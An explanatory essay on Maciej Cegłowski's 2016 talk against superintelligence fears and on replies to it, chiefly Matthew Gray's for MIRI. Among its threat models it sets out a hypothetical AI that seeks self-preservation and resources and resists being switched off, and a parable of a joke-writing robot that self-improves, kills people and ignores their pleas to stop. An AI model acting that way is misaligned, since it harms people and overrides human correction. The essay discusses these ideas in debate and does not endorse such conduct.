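# "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People": Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk and the replies to it

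## The talk, the book it answered and how it spread

*Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) is a talk by the Polish-American web developer Maciej Cegłowski against the fear that a very intelligent machine will destroy humanity. He gave the 45-minute talk on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference for web developers in Croatia, and put the text on his website, Idle Words. He thought that the arguments for the danger were weak, and that believing in it harms both the believers and the industry they run. The second complaint is unusual, and much of the later dispute is about whether it counts as an argument at all.

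Cegłowski is not an AI researcher. In *This Guy Right Here*, the about page of his site, Idle Words, he calls himself an "ex-painter and computer guy". He was born in Warsaw in 1975, moved to the United States at six, and has written essays on the site since 2002, mostly about travel and food. He makes his living from Pinboard, a paid bookmarking service that he has run alone since 2009. Between 2013 and 2017 he gave a series of talks criticizing the web industry's habits, especially its dependence on advertising and the surveillance that goes with it. The Zagreb talk was part of that series, which helps explain why so much of a talk about hypothetical machines is about how people in Silicon Valley behave.

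### Bostrom's book and its vocabulary

Cegłowski's talk answered *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford. (In the 2016 talk, Cegłowski mistakenly said the book had come out "last year".) It reached an unusually wide audience for a philosophy book from a university press. In August 2014 it was number 17 on the New York Times list of science bestsellers, and Elon Musk, agreeing with it, warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it in 2015. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that year that it was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. These are some of the "smart people" in Cegłowski's title.

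Scholars also responded to the book. Miles Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. The computer scientist Ernest Davis critiqued it, and Rob Bensinger replied to Davis on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long studied the danger Bostrom describes. Cegłowski was therefore joining an existing argument, but he brought it to a much larger and less patient audience.

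Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. A chess program does not qualify because it is superhuman only at chess. In Bostrom's account, an AI could reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which it redesigns itself to be more capable, then uses its new abilities to redesign itself again. If each round makes the next one quicker, capability could rise very fast, which writers on the subject call an intelligence explosion.

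Bostrom relies on two claims about goals to argue that a fast rise in capability could be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could have a trivial goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals share useful subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A machine built to prove theorems and a machine built to make paper clips would both do better with more computers, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. A very capable machine with a carelessly chosen goal could therefore have reasons to compete with humans without bearing them any ill will. Alignment is the work of preventing this by making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Cegłowski calls the people who worry about all this "alarmists". A more neutral term is "risk proponents",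 meaning people who hold that advanced AI could destroy or disempower humanity and that work on the problem should start early.

Bostrom is less certain than Cegłowski made him sound in Zagreb. Cegłowski said the book argues that, given modest assumptions, an intelligence explosion is "both dangerous and inevitable." Bostrom treats the explosion as a serious possibility and catastrophe as its plausible default outcome, and he leaves open whether human-level AI will take years or centuries to arrive.

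### Six premises and a robot that tells jokes

Cegłowski began with an older scare. In 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb, it occurred to someone to ask whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei, pressed together hard enough, fuse into magnesium and an alpha particle and release 17.7 million electronvolts. Nobody doubted the reaction. The physicists at Los Alamos had to find out whether it could sustain itself in the heat of the fireball, and they calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the calculation, Cegłowski said, because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. He then turned to machine intelligence as another possible runaway, and set out the six premises that Bostrom's argument needs:

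1. Thinking minds exist, so thinking is physically possible.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if extraordinarily complicated, arrangement of matter. With enough knowledge and technology, people could copy its structure and run the copy on electronic parts. (The physicist Roger Penrose, who suspects that something quantum happens in the brain, would object here, and so would anyone who thinks a brain needs a soul.)
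3. The space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster. A motorcycle does, but evolution could get to motorcycles only by first producing humans.
4. Computers can become much smaller and faster. All that the argument requires is that several more orders of magnitude be possible in principle, whatever economics or politics does to the pace.
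5. An artificial mind would run at electronic speed, in microseconds where a brain takes hours. It could also redesign itself and move into the new version without having to relearn everything at a human pace.
6. Whatever goals an AI had, it would want to improve itself, and would therefore redesign itself over and over.

If one accepts all six premises, the explosion follows. Once a machine reaches the human level, it no longer needs people to design its successor, and the process continues at the machine's own speed until it reaches some natural limit. Cegłowski objected little at this stage and said most people would find the premise about the brain easy to accept. His later objections mostly concern the idea that intelligence is a quantity one can keep raising, the speed of learning, and the wish for self-improvement.

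MIRI thought that he had misread the book on that last point. Matthew Gray (2017), in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, praised him for laying out Bostrom's full argument well but gave one example of a minor misstatement. Bostrom says that self-improvement, where feasible, is a useful subgoal for many goals, not that every general intelligence will want to improve itself. Cegłowski says that the AI will "want" to improve, but in the next sentence he says that it will "find it useful", which is close to Bostrom's claim. Gray calls the misstatement minor, but it affects how much a counterexample can prove. One brilliant and idle mind, such as the former roommate Cegłowski describes, refutes the claim that all intelligent agents want to improve themselves but does little to weaken the claim that self-improvement is useful for many goals.

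The premises also leave out the machine's goal. Cegłowski supplied one in a story about a team building a robot to say funny things. Every day the engineers redesign the software and listen to a joke. The early jokes are at the lower limit of human ability ("What's grey and can't swim? A castle."), but they improve, and the robot becomes clever enough to advise on its own redesign. Eventually it is funnier than anyone around it. Then the engineers go home for the weekend, and the robot repeatedly recompiles itself, each time getting better at self-improvement. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human who ever lived. It greets the team with a joke and they die laughing, as does everyone else who tries to communicate with it. A few people manage to send a message begging it to stop. It sends a charming reply, which kills them too, explaining that it does not care whether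 people live because its goal is just to be funny. It then builds spaceships to look for other species to amuse.

Cegłowski called the story a caricature, told to "vaccinate" his listeners against the argument. The caricature is fair. The robot keeps the same silly goal however intelligent it becomes, as the orthogonality thesis allows, and it takes up self-improvement and space travel because they serve that goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. Proponents of the argument usually tell the story with a machine that makes paper clips and uses up humanity for the iron in its blood. Cegłowski said they believe the only way out is a "moral fixed point", a set of values that stays stable through thousands of rounds of redesign. He compared a machine without one to the genie of folklore, who grants wishes so literally that the wisher regrets them.

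### Two lines of attack

After laying out the argument, Cegłowski criticized it from what he called the inside view and the outside view. He used "inside view" to mean judging a claim by the arguments for it, and "outside view" to mean considering what the claim resembles, who holds it and how similar claims have fared. He gave the example of robed strangers who come to the front door with an excellent case that a UFO is on its way.

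Cegłowski offered eleven arguments on the merits. Several question how much power intelligence brings. His examples include Stephen Hawking, who could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and Australian troops with machine guns, who failed to get rid of the emus. Other arguments concern motives, how neural networks improve in practice, the years any mind needs to grow up, and a lone genius's dependence on a whole civilisation. In the "Argument From Slavic Pessimism", Cegłowski asked how people who cannot even build a secure webcam could write a flawless moral code for a machine that rewrites itself. This argument fits poorly with the others, because a risk proponent could agree with all of it and be more frightened than before.

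Cegłowski opened the second half by asking what kind of person you become if you sincerely believe this. He then gave ten arguments under headings such as "Grandiosity", "Religion 2.0" and "AI Cosplay", the last being his name for believers who behave as they imagine a superintelligence would. He had introduced the outside view as a way of deciding what to believe, but he presented these ten as arguments about the effect of "AI obsession" on industry and culture. The two uses call for different evidence, because a belief can be bad for the people who hold it and still be true.

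Gray counts eleven arguments in this half too, because he includes a late section on alchemy. In it Cegłowski compares the present understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century chemistry, when alchemists kept notebooks, asked good questions and got a lot right, but lacked instruments precise enough for the discovery they needed. This comparison is about the state of a science and has little to do with who the believers are, so it fits better with the arguments on the merits.

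### How the talk spread

Most of the text's first readers found it about two months after the talk. On 23 December 2016 the culture blog Boing Boing (2016) ran an approving write-up by a science fiction writer who had co-written a novel on the same theme, *Rapture of the Nerds*. The writer called the idea of apocalyptic AI "fundamentally evidence-free" and accused Bostrom of sleight of hand, then went further than Cegłowski by arguing that the very rich use the story of AI to make inequality look natural and even beneficial. On the same day Nat Torkington (2016), in *Four short links*, recommended the talk to readers of the technical publisher O'Reilly ("It's all my favorite part"). On 2 January Weird Things published a sympathetic account, *how to tame your superintelligent robot* (2017), which credited Cegłowski with resisting the "Gospel of the Nerd Rapture".

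The biggest discussion took place on Hacker News, a forum for programmers owned by Y Combinator. Altman, who headed Y Combinator at the time, is one of the people Cegłowski mocks in the talk. One posting in December 2016 drew four comments and another drew 580. MIRI published Gray's point-by-point reply on 13 January 2017.

Users have reposted the talk to the forum several times since 2016. In thoughtpeddler's *Superintelligence* (2026), a thread that a user of that name opened on 1 June 2026, the forum's moderator listed the earlier discussions, which drew 580 comments in 2016, 248 in November 2018 and one in January 2023. The user suspected that news about AI prompts the reposts, and pointed for 2018 to Google's release of the language model BERT. This explanation is reasonable for 2018 but does not fit January 2023 well, when ChatGPT was two months old and AI was widely discussed, yet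 the post drew little response. The talk still drew interest elsewhere. In May 2023 a blogger reposted its opening as "helpful context for thinking about A.I" in (Roughly) Daily's *If everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains* (2023), a title taken from a line that Cegłowski quotes near the end.

The talk attracted fuller attention again in June 2026. The day after the new Hacker News thread, Boing Boing published *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise*, a short summary as friendly as the one ten years earlier. Another user posted Gray's reply to the forum. The commenters were more critical than the bloggers. One quoted the prediction that manipulation by the tech elite would provoke a public backlash and added, "How right the author was." Another called the talk one of the rare critiques that show an understanding of the case for AI doom, then listed a rebuttal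 to nearly every argument in it. A third used Cegłowski's atomic bomb example against him, arguing that the physicists of 1945 had hard numbers and nobody has such numbers for AI. Several pointed out that people get cats into carriers all the time.

Cegłowski has since looked for work in the field himself. In an undated statement for possible employers, he asks for a role studying the "social and civilizational consequences of AI" with organisations that recognise how transformative the technology is but are uneasy about the "cramped terms of the current debate". The statement doesn't show a change of mind, because he had already told the audience in Zagreb that machine intelligence would affect the world in profound ways, and he doesn't withdraw his objections to Bostrom.

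## Cegłowski's position: a persuasive argument can be a reason for suspicion

Cegłowski accepts much of the argument he attacks, including the premises that minds are physical and that no law limits intelligence to the human level. He told his audience that the cleverest possible mind might be twice as clever as a person or sixty thousand times as clever, and that nobody knows how to find out which. He allows that superintelligence may be possible, but he doubts that anyone knows enough to say how such a mind would arise or behave, and he distrusts the way clever people have become so sure of it.

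### The voice on the car radio

In his twenties, Cegłowski lived in Vermont. After evening flights back from business trips, he often drove home for an hour through dark forest, listening to Art Bell, who interviewed conspiracy theorists on an all-night talk show. Some nights he got home badly frightened, and on others he pulled over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was "an incredibly persuadable person", and he said that scenarios about AI give him the same feeling.

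The anecdote contains an argument. Cegłowski had felt this mixture of fright and certainty many times, and no UFO had ever appeared. When the feeling returned as he read about superintelligence, he had good reason not to treat it as evidence that the danger was real.

Some years after Vermont, Cegłowski found a name for the problem in Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, first published it on LiveJournal and reposted it, slightly edited, on his later blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2019. A friend had complained to him that most people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, because they won't accept a conclusion even when shown a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that it would be terrible if most people had this skill.

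Alexander had learned this from pseudohistory. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and found it so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they were devastating, but the rebuttals to the rebuttals won him back, and he kept switching sides for several more rounds. He stopped after reading other cranks, who each had seemingly overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Some of these arguments had to be wrong, yet all had seemed practically proven, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe, and he will not change his mind even if someone brings him a brilliant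 case that the Early Bronze Age happened differently and he agrees that it makes complete sense.

Alexander calls this the correct response under Bayesian probability. To update the odds of a claim after seeing some evidence, one multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives a new theory of the Bronze Age odds of 1 to 99. If sound historians convince him nine times in ten and cranks only one time in ten, a convincing book has a likelihood ratio of nine, and he should raise his odds to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. If cranks also convince him nine times in ten, the ratio is one, and his odds should stay at 1 to 99 even if he can't answer the book's argument.

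Alexander's conclusion is narrower than Cegłowski suggested in Zagreb, when he said that Alexander had decided he "could not trust his judgement". Alexander trusts his own reason in most cases, and makes an exception for infamously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He recommends more caution for most people, saying that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time, or at least the last skill they should learn. But he is glad that some people never develop the helplessness, because although they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is false. On balance he thinks the helplessness is "a pretty useful social safety valve most of the time".

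In the essay, Alexander lists arguments that even the smartest people he knows decline to live by, though he has never heard anyone refute them coherently. They include Bostrom's argument that we probably live in a computer simulation and Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. Cegłowski attacks both kinds of reasoning in the second half of his talk, where he calls enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities "the hallmark of AI alarmism".

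### Clever converts and visitors in robes

Many believers in superintelligence are, in Cegłowski's words, "freakishly smart", and can out-argue their listeners. He asks whether something about very clever minds might leave them open to "religious conversion" on this subject and also make them unusually good at converting others. If so, listeners would hear an excellent case for superintelligence whether or not the danger was real, and the quality of the case would be weak evidence that it was. Cegłowski poses this as a question and offers no data.

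Alexander's essay suggests why very clever people might be more easily persuaded by bad arguments. He suggests that ordinary people would lose an argument to any skilled talker and so learn to reject whatever sounds weird, while very clever people have had no reason to learn this because they have never met an argument above their level. He mentions a study that found terrorists were disproportionately well-off and college-educated, and that many were engineers. An engineer who hears a good argument for terrorism may think he ought to become a terrorist, while someone more used to losing arguments would say "You can prove anything with arguments" and dismiss it.

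Programmers can at least discover their mistakes when their programs crash. Cegłowski thought the theory of superintelligence lacked even this check. He called it "string theory for computer programmers" because it was fun to think about but no experiment of the time could test it. People could build "crystal palaces of thought" from first principles and never find out which step was wrong. He thought anyone who could follow a long chain of abstract reasoning to a preposterous conclusion, and feel confident in it, was the wrong person to run a culture.

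So far the reasoning only gives a listener grounds to return to what he believed before he heard the argument. Cegłowski wanted to give him grounds for believing the argument less, so he told a story about visitors in robes who come to the door and explain that a UFO will reach Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". On the inside view, the householder asks the normal sceptical questions, such as how they learned of it and why they think it is coming, and after an hour he is more certain than he has ever been of anything. On the outside view, the visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison "in a really creepy way", and all his experience indicates that they belong to a cult.

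If the visitors are good enough at arguing, their case will sound perfect to the householder even if it is false. But their skill can't change the evidence of the beads and the compound, which he can see for himself and compare with what he knows of other groups. The visitors also have a brilliant explanation of why he should ignore his instincts. Cegłowski answers that this is "the inside view talking", meaning that it is one more argument from the same people, and the householder already has reason to doubt that he can judge their arguments.

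Cegłowski and his critics disagree mainly about whether the look of a group is fair evidence about its beliefs. He made the fairly modest request that even listeners who found the arguments persuasive let the culture around those arguments make them "hesitate to take it seriously". He ended by telling his audience to be like Stephen Hawking's cat and not let "the geniuses running your industry talk you into anything".

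### Alchemists of the mind

Someone who distrusts his own judgement can rely on an established science, as Alexander relies on archaeology. Cegłowski believes that no such science of the mind exists yet, and he compares the field's current state to alchemy. He means the comparison kindly. Alchemists were diligent bench chemists, and they were right that matter consists of tiny bits which combine into different substances. But they still needed to discover mass balance, the fact that the products of a reaction weigh as much as the ingredients, and modern chemistry did not begin until the eighteenth century. Some of the products were gases that drifted off, and the alchemists could not measure precisely enough to notice what was missing.

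The alchemists also had misleading clues. Mercury is the only metal that is liquid at room temperature, which seemed deeply significant to them, so they put it at the centre of their system and of their search for the Philosopher's Stone, which was supposed to turn base metals into gold. Cegłowski said that mercury is not very interesting chemically. It is also poisonous to the brain, and alchemists who handled it for long enough began to have strange thoughts. He said that thought experiments about superintelligence have a similar effect.

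Cegłowski then imagined sending a modern chemistry textbook back to Isaac Newton or his fellow alchemist George Starkey. They would look first for the Philosopher's Stone and learn that their successors had found it, since physicists can make gold. But the gold is radioactive and hardly anyone wants it, and the same knowledge yields a metal that will destroy a city if two handfuls are brought together fast enough. They would also learn that stars turn one element into another all the time, and that a single force both makes lightning and holds their bodies together. The alchemists were right that people could transmute metals, but they had no idea what doing it would involve or what it would be good for.

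This explains how Cegłowski can accept that machines may one day think far better than people and still dismiss detailed accounts of what they would do. Researchers have clues about the mind. They know that intelligent creatures sleep and dream, that children have to play before they reach their full capacity, that emotion and language affect thought, and that some computer programs seem to process images much as the brain does. The most important clue is consciousness, but he thinks researchers understand it too poorly even to frame scientific questions about it. Nobody can tell which of these clues will prove misleading, as mercury did for the alchemists. An alchemist holding a rock and a piece of wood thought of both as "substance" and didn't know that the wood was vastly more complex. Cegłowski suspects that people now make equally large mistakes about minds.

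His objections to the argument itself often take the same agnostic form. "For all we know", he says, human intelligence is a trade-off, and a much cleverer being would sink into despair or spend its time in contemplation. He only needs to show that present knowledge can't rule this out, because the story of the runaway machine depends on ruling it out. Sometimes he is more confident, as when he calls it "very likely" that a paper-clip machine would write poems about paper clips.

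### Why burning the sky was a better question

The atomic bomb story at the start of the talk is part of the same argument. Cegłowski calls the worry about igniting the atmosphere "a legitimate concern", but he does not describe the fear of a runaway machine that way. The physicists at Los Alamos could work out whether the atmosphere would ignite because they had a theory that applied.

Cegłowski simplified the history. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere to the physicist Edward Teller at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, three years earlier than in Cegłowski's version. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that a fission bomb would not produce the heat or pressure required. Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of the laboratory, still travelled to Michigan that summer to consult Arthur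 Compton, an expert on how very hot gases cool. They concluded that they needed experiments to be sure. But when the first bomb went off in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in Wiescher and Langanke's judgement, nobody could rule out ignition.

Teller and two colleagues set out the theory in a secret report the following year. Air heated by a bomb gains energy as nitrogen nuclei fuse, and loses energy as its electrons give off X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. The three men had no measured rate of fusion, so they estimated one from the size of the nuclei and the strength of their electrical repulsion. They divided the loss by the gain and called the result the safety factor. It shrank as the temperature rose, but always stayed above one. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National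 Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rate, without telling the young physicists who used it why the measurement was needed. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller had assumed.

Bethe did not accept that there had ever been a risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had been prepared to stop the project if the chance of disaster exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived that number in 1975. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's reply that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Bethe and the two historians of the episode differ over how much a theorist may claim before anyone has done the measurement. Cegłowski overstated how settled the matter was in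 1945 only if the historians are right.

Cegłowski's contrast also holds on the historians' account, which may even strengthen it. The physicists lacked an important number, but they knew which number it was, how to estimate it, and how to build a machine to check. Cegłowski's alchemists could have done none of this for transmutation. If he is right about the state of the science, nobody can do it for a mind that redesigns itself either, because nobody can say what units to measure its gains in or what would use them up.

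Near the end of the talk, he returned to the bomb and said that worrying about superintelligence is as if the scientists had thought only about igniting the atmosphere and "forgot that they were also making nuclear weapons". He also quoted a warning that if people contemplate the infinite instead of fixing the drains, many of them will die of cholera. He was no longer agnostic when he turned to present harms. He named people who use machine learning to exploit others, careless designers who build immoral behaviour into automated systems, and surveillance that has become part of ordinary life. One can recognise all of these without a theory of mind.

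### Mars

Cegłowski's more recent essays are about other subjects. Everything he posted on Idle Words from May 2024 to March 2026 was about spaceflight, and in *New Martian Writing* (2026) he announced a newsletter of weekly essays on Mars. In the Doom Debates podcast episode *Maciej Ceglowski, Pinboard Founder, Says the Idea of Superintelligence "Eats Smart People"* (2024), the host reacts to the 2016 Zagreb talk rather than interviewing Cegłowski.

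He has kept arguing in the same way, though. In *Why Not Mars* (2023) he argued against sending astronauts there, partly because automated spacecraft now do more than people can at about a hundredth of the cost. He also called the American Mars programme a "faith-based initiative", driven by a small group who believe in going to Mars "the way some people believe in ghosts or cryptocurrency". In March 2026 he wrote that NASA should not put a crew in its Orion capsule, because the agency was relying on models that had already failed to predict damage to the heat shield. He wanted a test flight without astronauts first. Here he treated poor understanding as a reason for more caution, but Orion had already flown around the Moon and come back with holes in its heat shield.

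## The risk proponents' position and a view between the two

Risk proponents argue that people should be more careful with a dangerous machine when they understand it poorly, and Cegłowski later reasoned much the same way about the Orion capsule. They hold that a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal could do enormous harm, that companies have reasons to build such machines, and that researchers can already do useful work on the problem.

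The most detailed written answer to the Zagreb talk is Matthew Gray's reply for MIRI. That is the name in the byline, but MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) calls him Matthew Graves, a new staff writer, and describes the reply as his first piece for MIRI's blog. In *User:Vaniver*, his profile on the wiki of the forum LessWrong, Graves describes himself as a former data scientist who had earlier been a PhD student in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions. That training shows in the reply, which discusses at length what to do before one knows the answer.

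Few others have answered Cegłowski by name. Luke Muehlhauser (2015) began a list of proponents' answers to particular critics, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, and later extended it. Only one of its twenty entries, Gray's, is about Cegłowski. Muehlhauser labelled most entries with the subject of the dispute, such as "timelines" or "malevolence confusion" (the mistaken idea that proponents expect machines to turn evil), and labelled the Cegłowski entry "various". In August 2024 Liron Shapira replied to Cegłowski on his podcast, Doom Debates.

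### Starting before the danger is near

Gray argues for an early start. If the danger is as easy to avert as some optimists think, starting early wastes a little effort, but if it is difficult but possible to avert, starting late may mean losing a great deal. He also expects the problems of extraordinarily capable systems to be more complex than those of present ones, and so to need more time.

Symbols make the comparison easier to examine, though Gray uses none. Let *p* be the probability that the problem is hard but solvable, *d* the amount by which an early start raises the chance of solving it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of starting early. An early start is worthwhile if *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. If *p* is one in ten and *d* is one in a hundred, the loss has to be more than a thousand times the cost. A catastrophe for humanity would easily exceed that if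 the cost is some researchers' salaries, even without counting trillions of future people. With much smaller values of *p* and *d*, however, this would become the kind of argument Cegłowski objects to, in which an enormous number makes up for a tiny probability.

Cegłowski would also dispute the cost, *c*, because he would include the social harms of the belief in it. Gray expects that attention to one danger of AI will draw attention to others.

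The comparison with alchemy bears on *d*. An alchemist in 1680 who foresaw nuclear war could have done nothing useful to prevent it, and if the science of mind is in a similar state, early work on alignment may be equally useless. Gray answers that people can sometimes tell which mysteries they can ignore. He thinks engineers might build a machine that pursues its goals flexibly without making it conscious or understanding what makes humans conscious. If so, they can ignore consciousness, the clue Cegłowski thought most important. But Gray offers this only as a possibility, and it doesn't help with mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

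Gray wants people to start early because the problem is important and there is relevant technical research to do now. His argument doesn't include a date for the arrival of superintelligence. Cegłowski had pointed out that the successful AI of 2016 came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, and that these networks had no obvious part that a machine could keep tweaking to improve itself. Gray says this may or may not be true, but that it doesn't affect his case. Critics and proponents still often argue about timing, which is the most common label on Muehlhauser's list and appears beside seven of the twenty entries.

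In the weeks around Gray's reply, for example, MIRI told its readers that JASON, a group that advises the US Department of Defense, had called claims of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed". JASON saw no sign of a coming revolution in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. By Gray's reasoning, JASON could have been wrong to dismiss the threat even if it was right that there were no such signs.

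Gray's goal for early research is more modest than the "moral fixed point" of Cegłowski's talk. He wants researchers to find ways to give machines limited tasks instead of open-ended goals, make them accept correction, and measure how much they disturb their surroundings so that designers can limit it. The aim is to get the benefits of very capable AI without having to get everything right the first time. Proponents disagree about how to do this. MIRI's newsletter also pointed readers to an account of why its own researchers and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, were pursuing different lines of research.

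### Arguing where experiments cost too much

Cegłowski complained that nobody could test the theory of superintelligence by experiment. Gray agrees and calls this "a huge problem", but he does not think it justifies ignoring the danger. He ranks problems by how much harm a failed experiment would do. Someone who builds a bad sandcastle can build another. A bad aeroplane may kill the test pilot, so engineers do more of the work on paper before anyone flies it. Dangers to all of humanity are the most extreme case, because a full test that went wrong would leave nobody to learn from it. Gray therefore thinks people have to rely heavily on argument, but he wants them to test whatever they can.

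He also describes how MIRI tries to avoid building what Cegłowski called crystal palaces. Its researchers approach the problem from several directions, choose questions that matter for many possible kinds of machine, and turn vague requirements into formal ones. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who recommends asking how one would do something with unlimited computing power. A researcher who answers that question can't just assume that some algorithm will handle the details, and has to put an idea on a whiteboard that is simple enough for a colleague to see if it is wrong.

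This answers about half of the complaint. A colleague at the whiteboard can find a mistake in the reasoning, but the two of them can't test there whether the assumptions fit any machine that people will actually build. The agenda of Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and their colleagues, which Gray mentions as an alternative to MIRI's, is less open to this objection because they chose problems that are easier to study in present or near-future systems and that seem likely to matter later too.

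Gray also says that a useful argument is more likely to work when its conclusion is true than when it is false, and he distrusts outside views because he thinks they fail this test. Alexander's likelihood ratio is the same test, but the two writers differ over how well a reader can apply it. Gray's advice suits someone who can tell good arguments from bad ones in the field concerned, but Alexander was writing about a field in which he had found that he couldn't.

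### The five cruxes

Gray ends by looking for cruxes, points on which a change of mind would change one's view of the whole dispute. He lists five of his beliefs and says that giving up any one of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski.

1. Values and capability are independent, so an agent can grow in power without growing in benevolence. This is a modest form of the orthogonality thesis. If it were false, people could hope that any machine clever enough to threaten them would also be too good to do so.
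2. Other things being equal, more computational ability leads to more power. If this is wrong, a machine could outthink everyone and still get nowhere, which is what Cegłowski wanted to show with his cats and emus.
3. Computational ability can help a machine to improve itself, and the resulting loop can have a doubling time closer to weeks than to years. This determines how long people would have to notice a mistake and correct it. If ability has units at all, a machine that doubled it every two weeks would have about 67 million times as much after a year. A machine that doubled it every two years would have gained about 40%.
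4. There are strong economic incentives to create autonomous agents that more or less maximise the objectives their makers give them. Without such incentives, people might simply never build the dangerous kind of machine. Gray adds elsewhere in the reply that maximising is easier to specify than laziness, since the mathematics of game theory, economics and AI describes agents that maximise something.
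5. Human empathy, moral reasoning and restraint rely partly on special features of the brain that general problem-solving doesn't require. Engineers would then find it simpler to build a problem solver without empathy than one with it. The independence of values and capability makes an uncaring machine possible, and this makes it the likely result of taking the easier route.

Cegłowski attacks several of these beliefs directly, but he could easily accept the one about economic incentives, since he had spent years criticising what the web industry builds for money. Even people whom proponents read were unsure how fast AI would improve itself. In the newsletter that announced Gray's reply, MIRI linked to a report that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research group Google Brain, saw great promise in software that could take over some of the work of machine-learning experts, which would be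 the beginning of a self-improvement loop. It also linked to an argument by the data scientist Sarah Constantin that steady improvements in processing power were bringing only steady or diminishing gains in performance, which is a reason self-improvement might be slow.

Gray says that giving up any one of the five beliefs would change his view a lot, so a sceptic does not have to refute them all. Someone who gave each belief an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give all five only about a 33% chance of being true. The true figure for that person would probably be higher, because the beliefs overlap. For example, a machine that uses its ability to improve itself also shows ability bringing power. Even a one-in-three chance would be more than enough for Gray's argument about starting early, provided that early work does some good.

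That proviso is missing from the list. Gray asserts elsewhere in the reply that useful research is possible now. Cegłowski's comparison with alchemy is aimed at this claim, so it is probably a crux for both of them. Gray says that his list is incomplete and that the two sides would need a longer exchange to agree on one. His five beliefs also leave out much of what Cegłowski mocks, including immortality, the conquest of the galaxy and the chance that we live in a simulation. A person could reject all of those and still accept Gray's case.

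### Running the numbers

Gray is polite to Cegłowski, but other proponents were less patient with critics who they thought were discussing the believers instead of the belief. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and a colleague accused the AI researcher Oren Etzioni of an ad hominem attack on Bostrom. Etzioni had surveyed experts and published an article whose subtitle said that few of the people who should really know think AI threatens humanity. Russell, who had taken part in the survey, said Etzioni had completely misconstrued his response. The two also argued that Etzioni's results agreed with the survey results that Bostrom cites.

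Some of Bostrom's defenders made a similar complaint about the Zagreb talk, using its opening story. The physicists at Los Alamos did not make fun of the colleague who worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculation, because everyone's life depended on the answer. These defenders said that a critic who wanted to know whether superintelligence was dangerous would do the same, and would also consider how Bostrom might reply.

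The second half of this complaint is a little too strong. Cegłowski anticipates the objection that his example of Stephen Hawking and the cat is unfair because Hawking is disabled, and he answers that an AI on a server would have no body either. But he seldom considers how a proponent would reply. He made twenty-one arguments in 45 minutes, which left about two minutes for each.

Cegłowski's better answer to the demand for a calculation is that nobody knows what to calculate. But that is a reason for both sides to be less confident. He calls the arguments for superintelligence "somewhat silly" and says that the pressing ethical questions about machine learning are not about machines taking over the world. These are judgements about how seriously to take the danger, and someone who is agnostic about it needs a further reason to make them.

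### Counting the resemblance once

Other readers of the talk take a position between Cegłowski's and Gray's. They agree with Cegłowski that people who fear superintelligence resemble the followers of many failed prophets. Both groups expect an apocalypse or eternal life, and such large hopes and fears are known to distort people's judgement. These readers think that someone who hears about AI risk for the first time and is reminded of a doomsday sect has noticed real evidence against the idea, and that proponents should admit this and lower their confidence accordingly.

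On this middle view, one should count the resemblance once and then look at the other evidence, including how this belief differs from the failed ones. The most obvious difference is its supporters. Gray names ten well-known AI researchers, among them Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, to show that the idea looks respectable even on the surface. MIRI reported that a number of top AI researchers had signed the Asilomar AI Principles, which were drawn up around a conference in California and include cautions about recursive self-improvement and superintelligent AI. The people who expected the world to end in 2012 had no comparable support from astronomers. But AI experts were divided, as JASON's verdict in the same newsletter shows.

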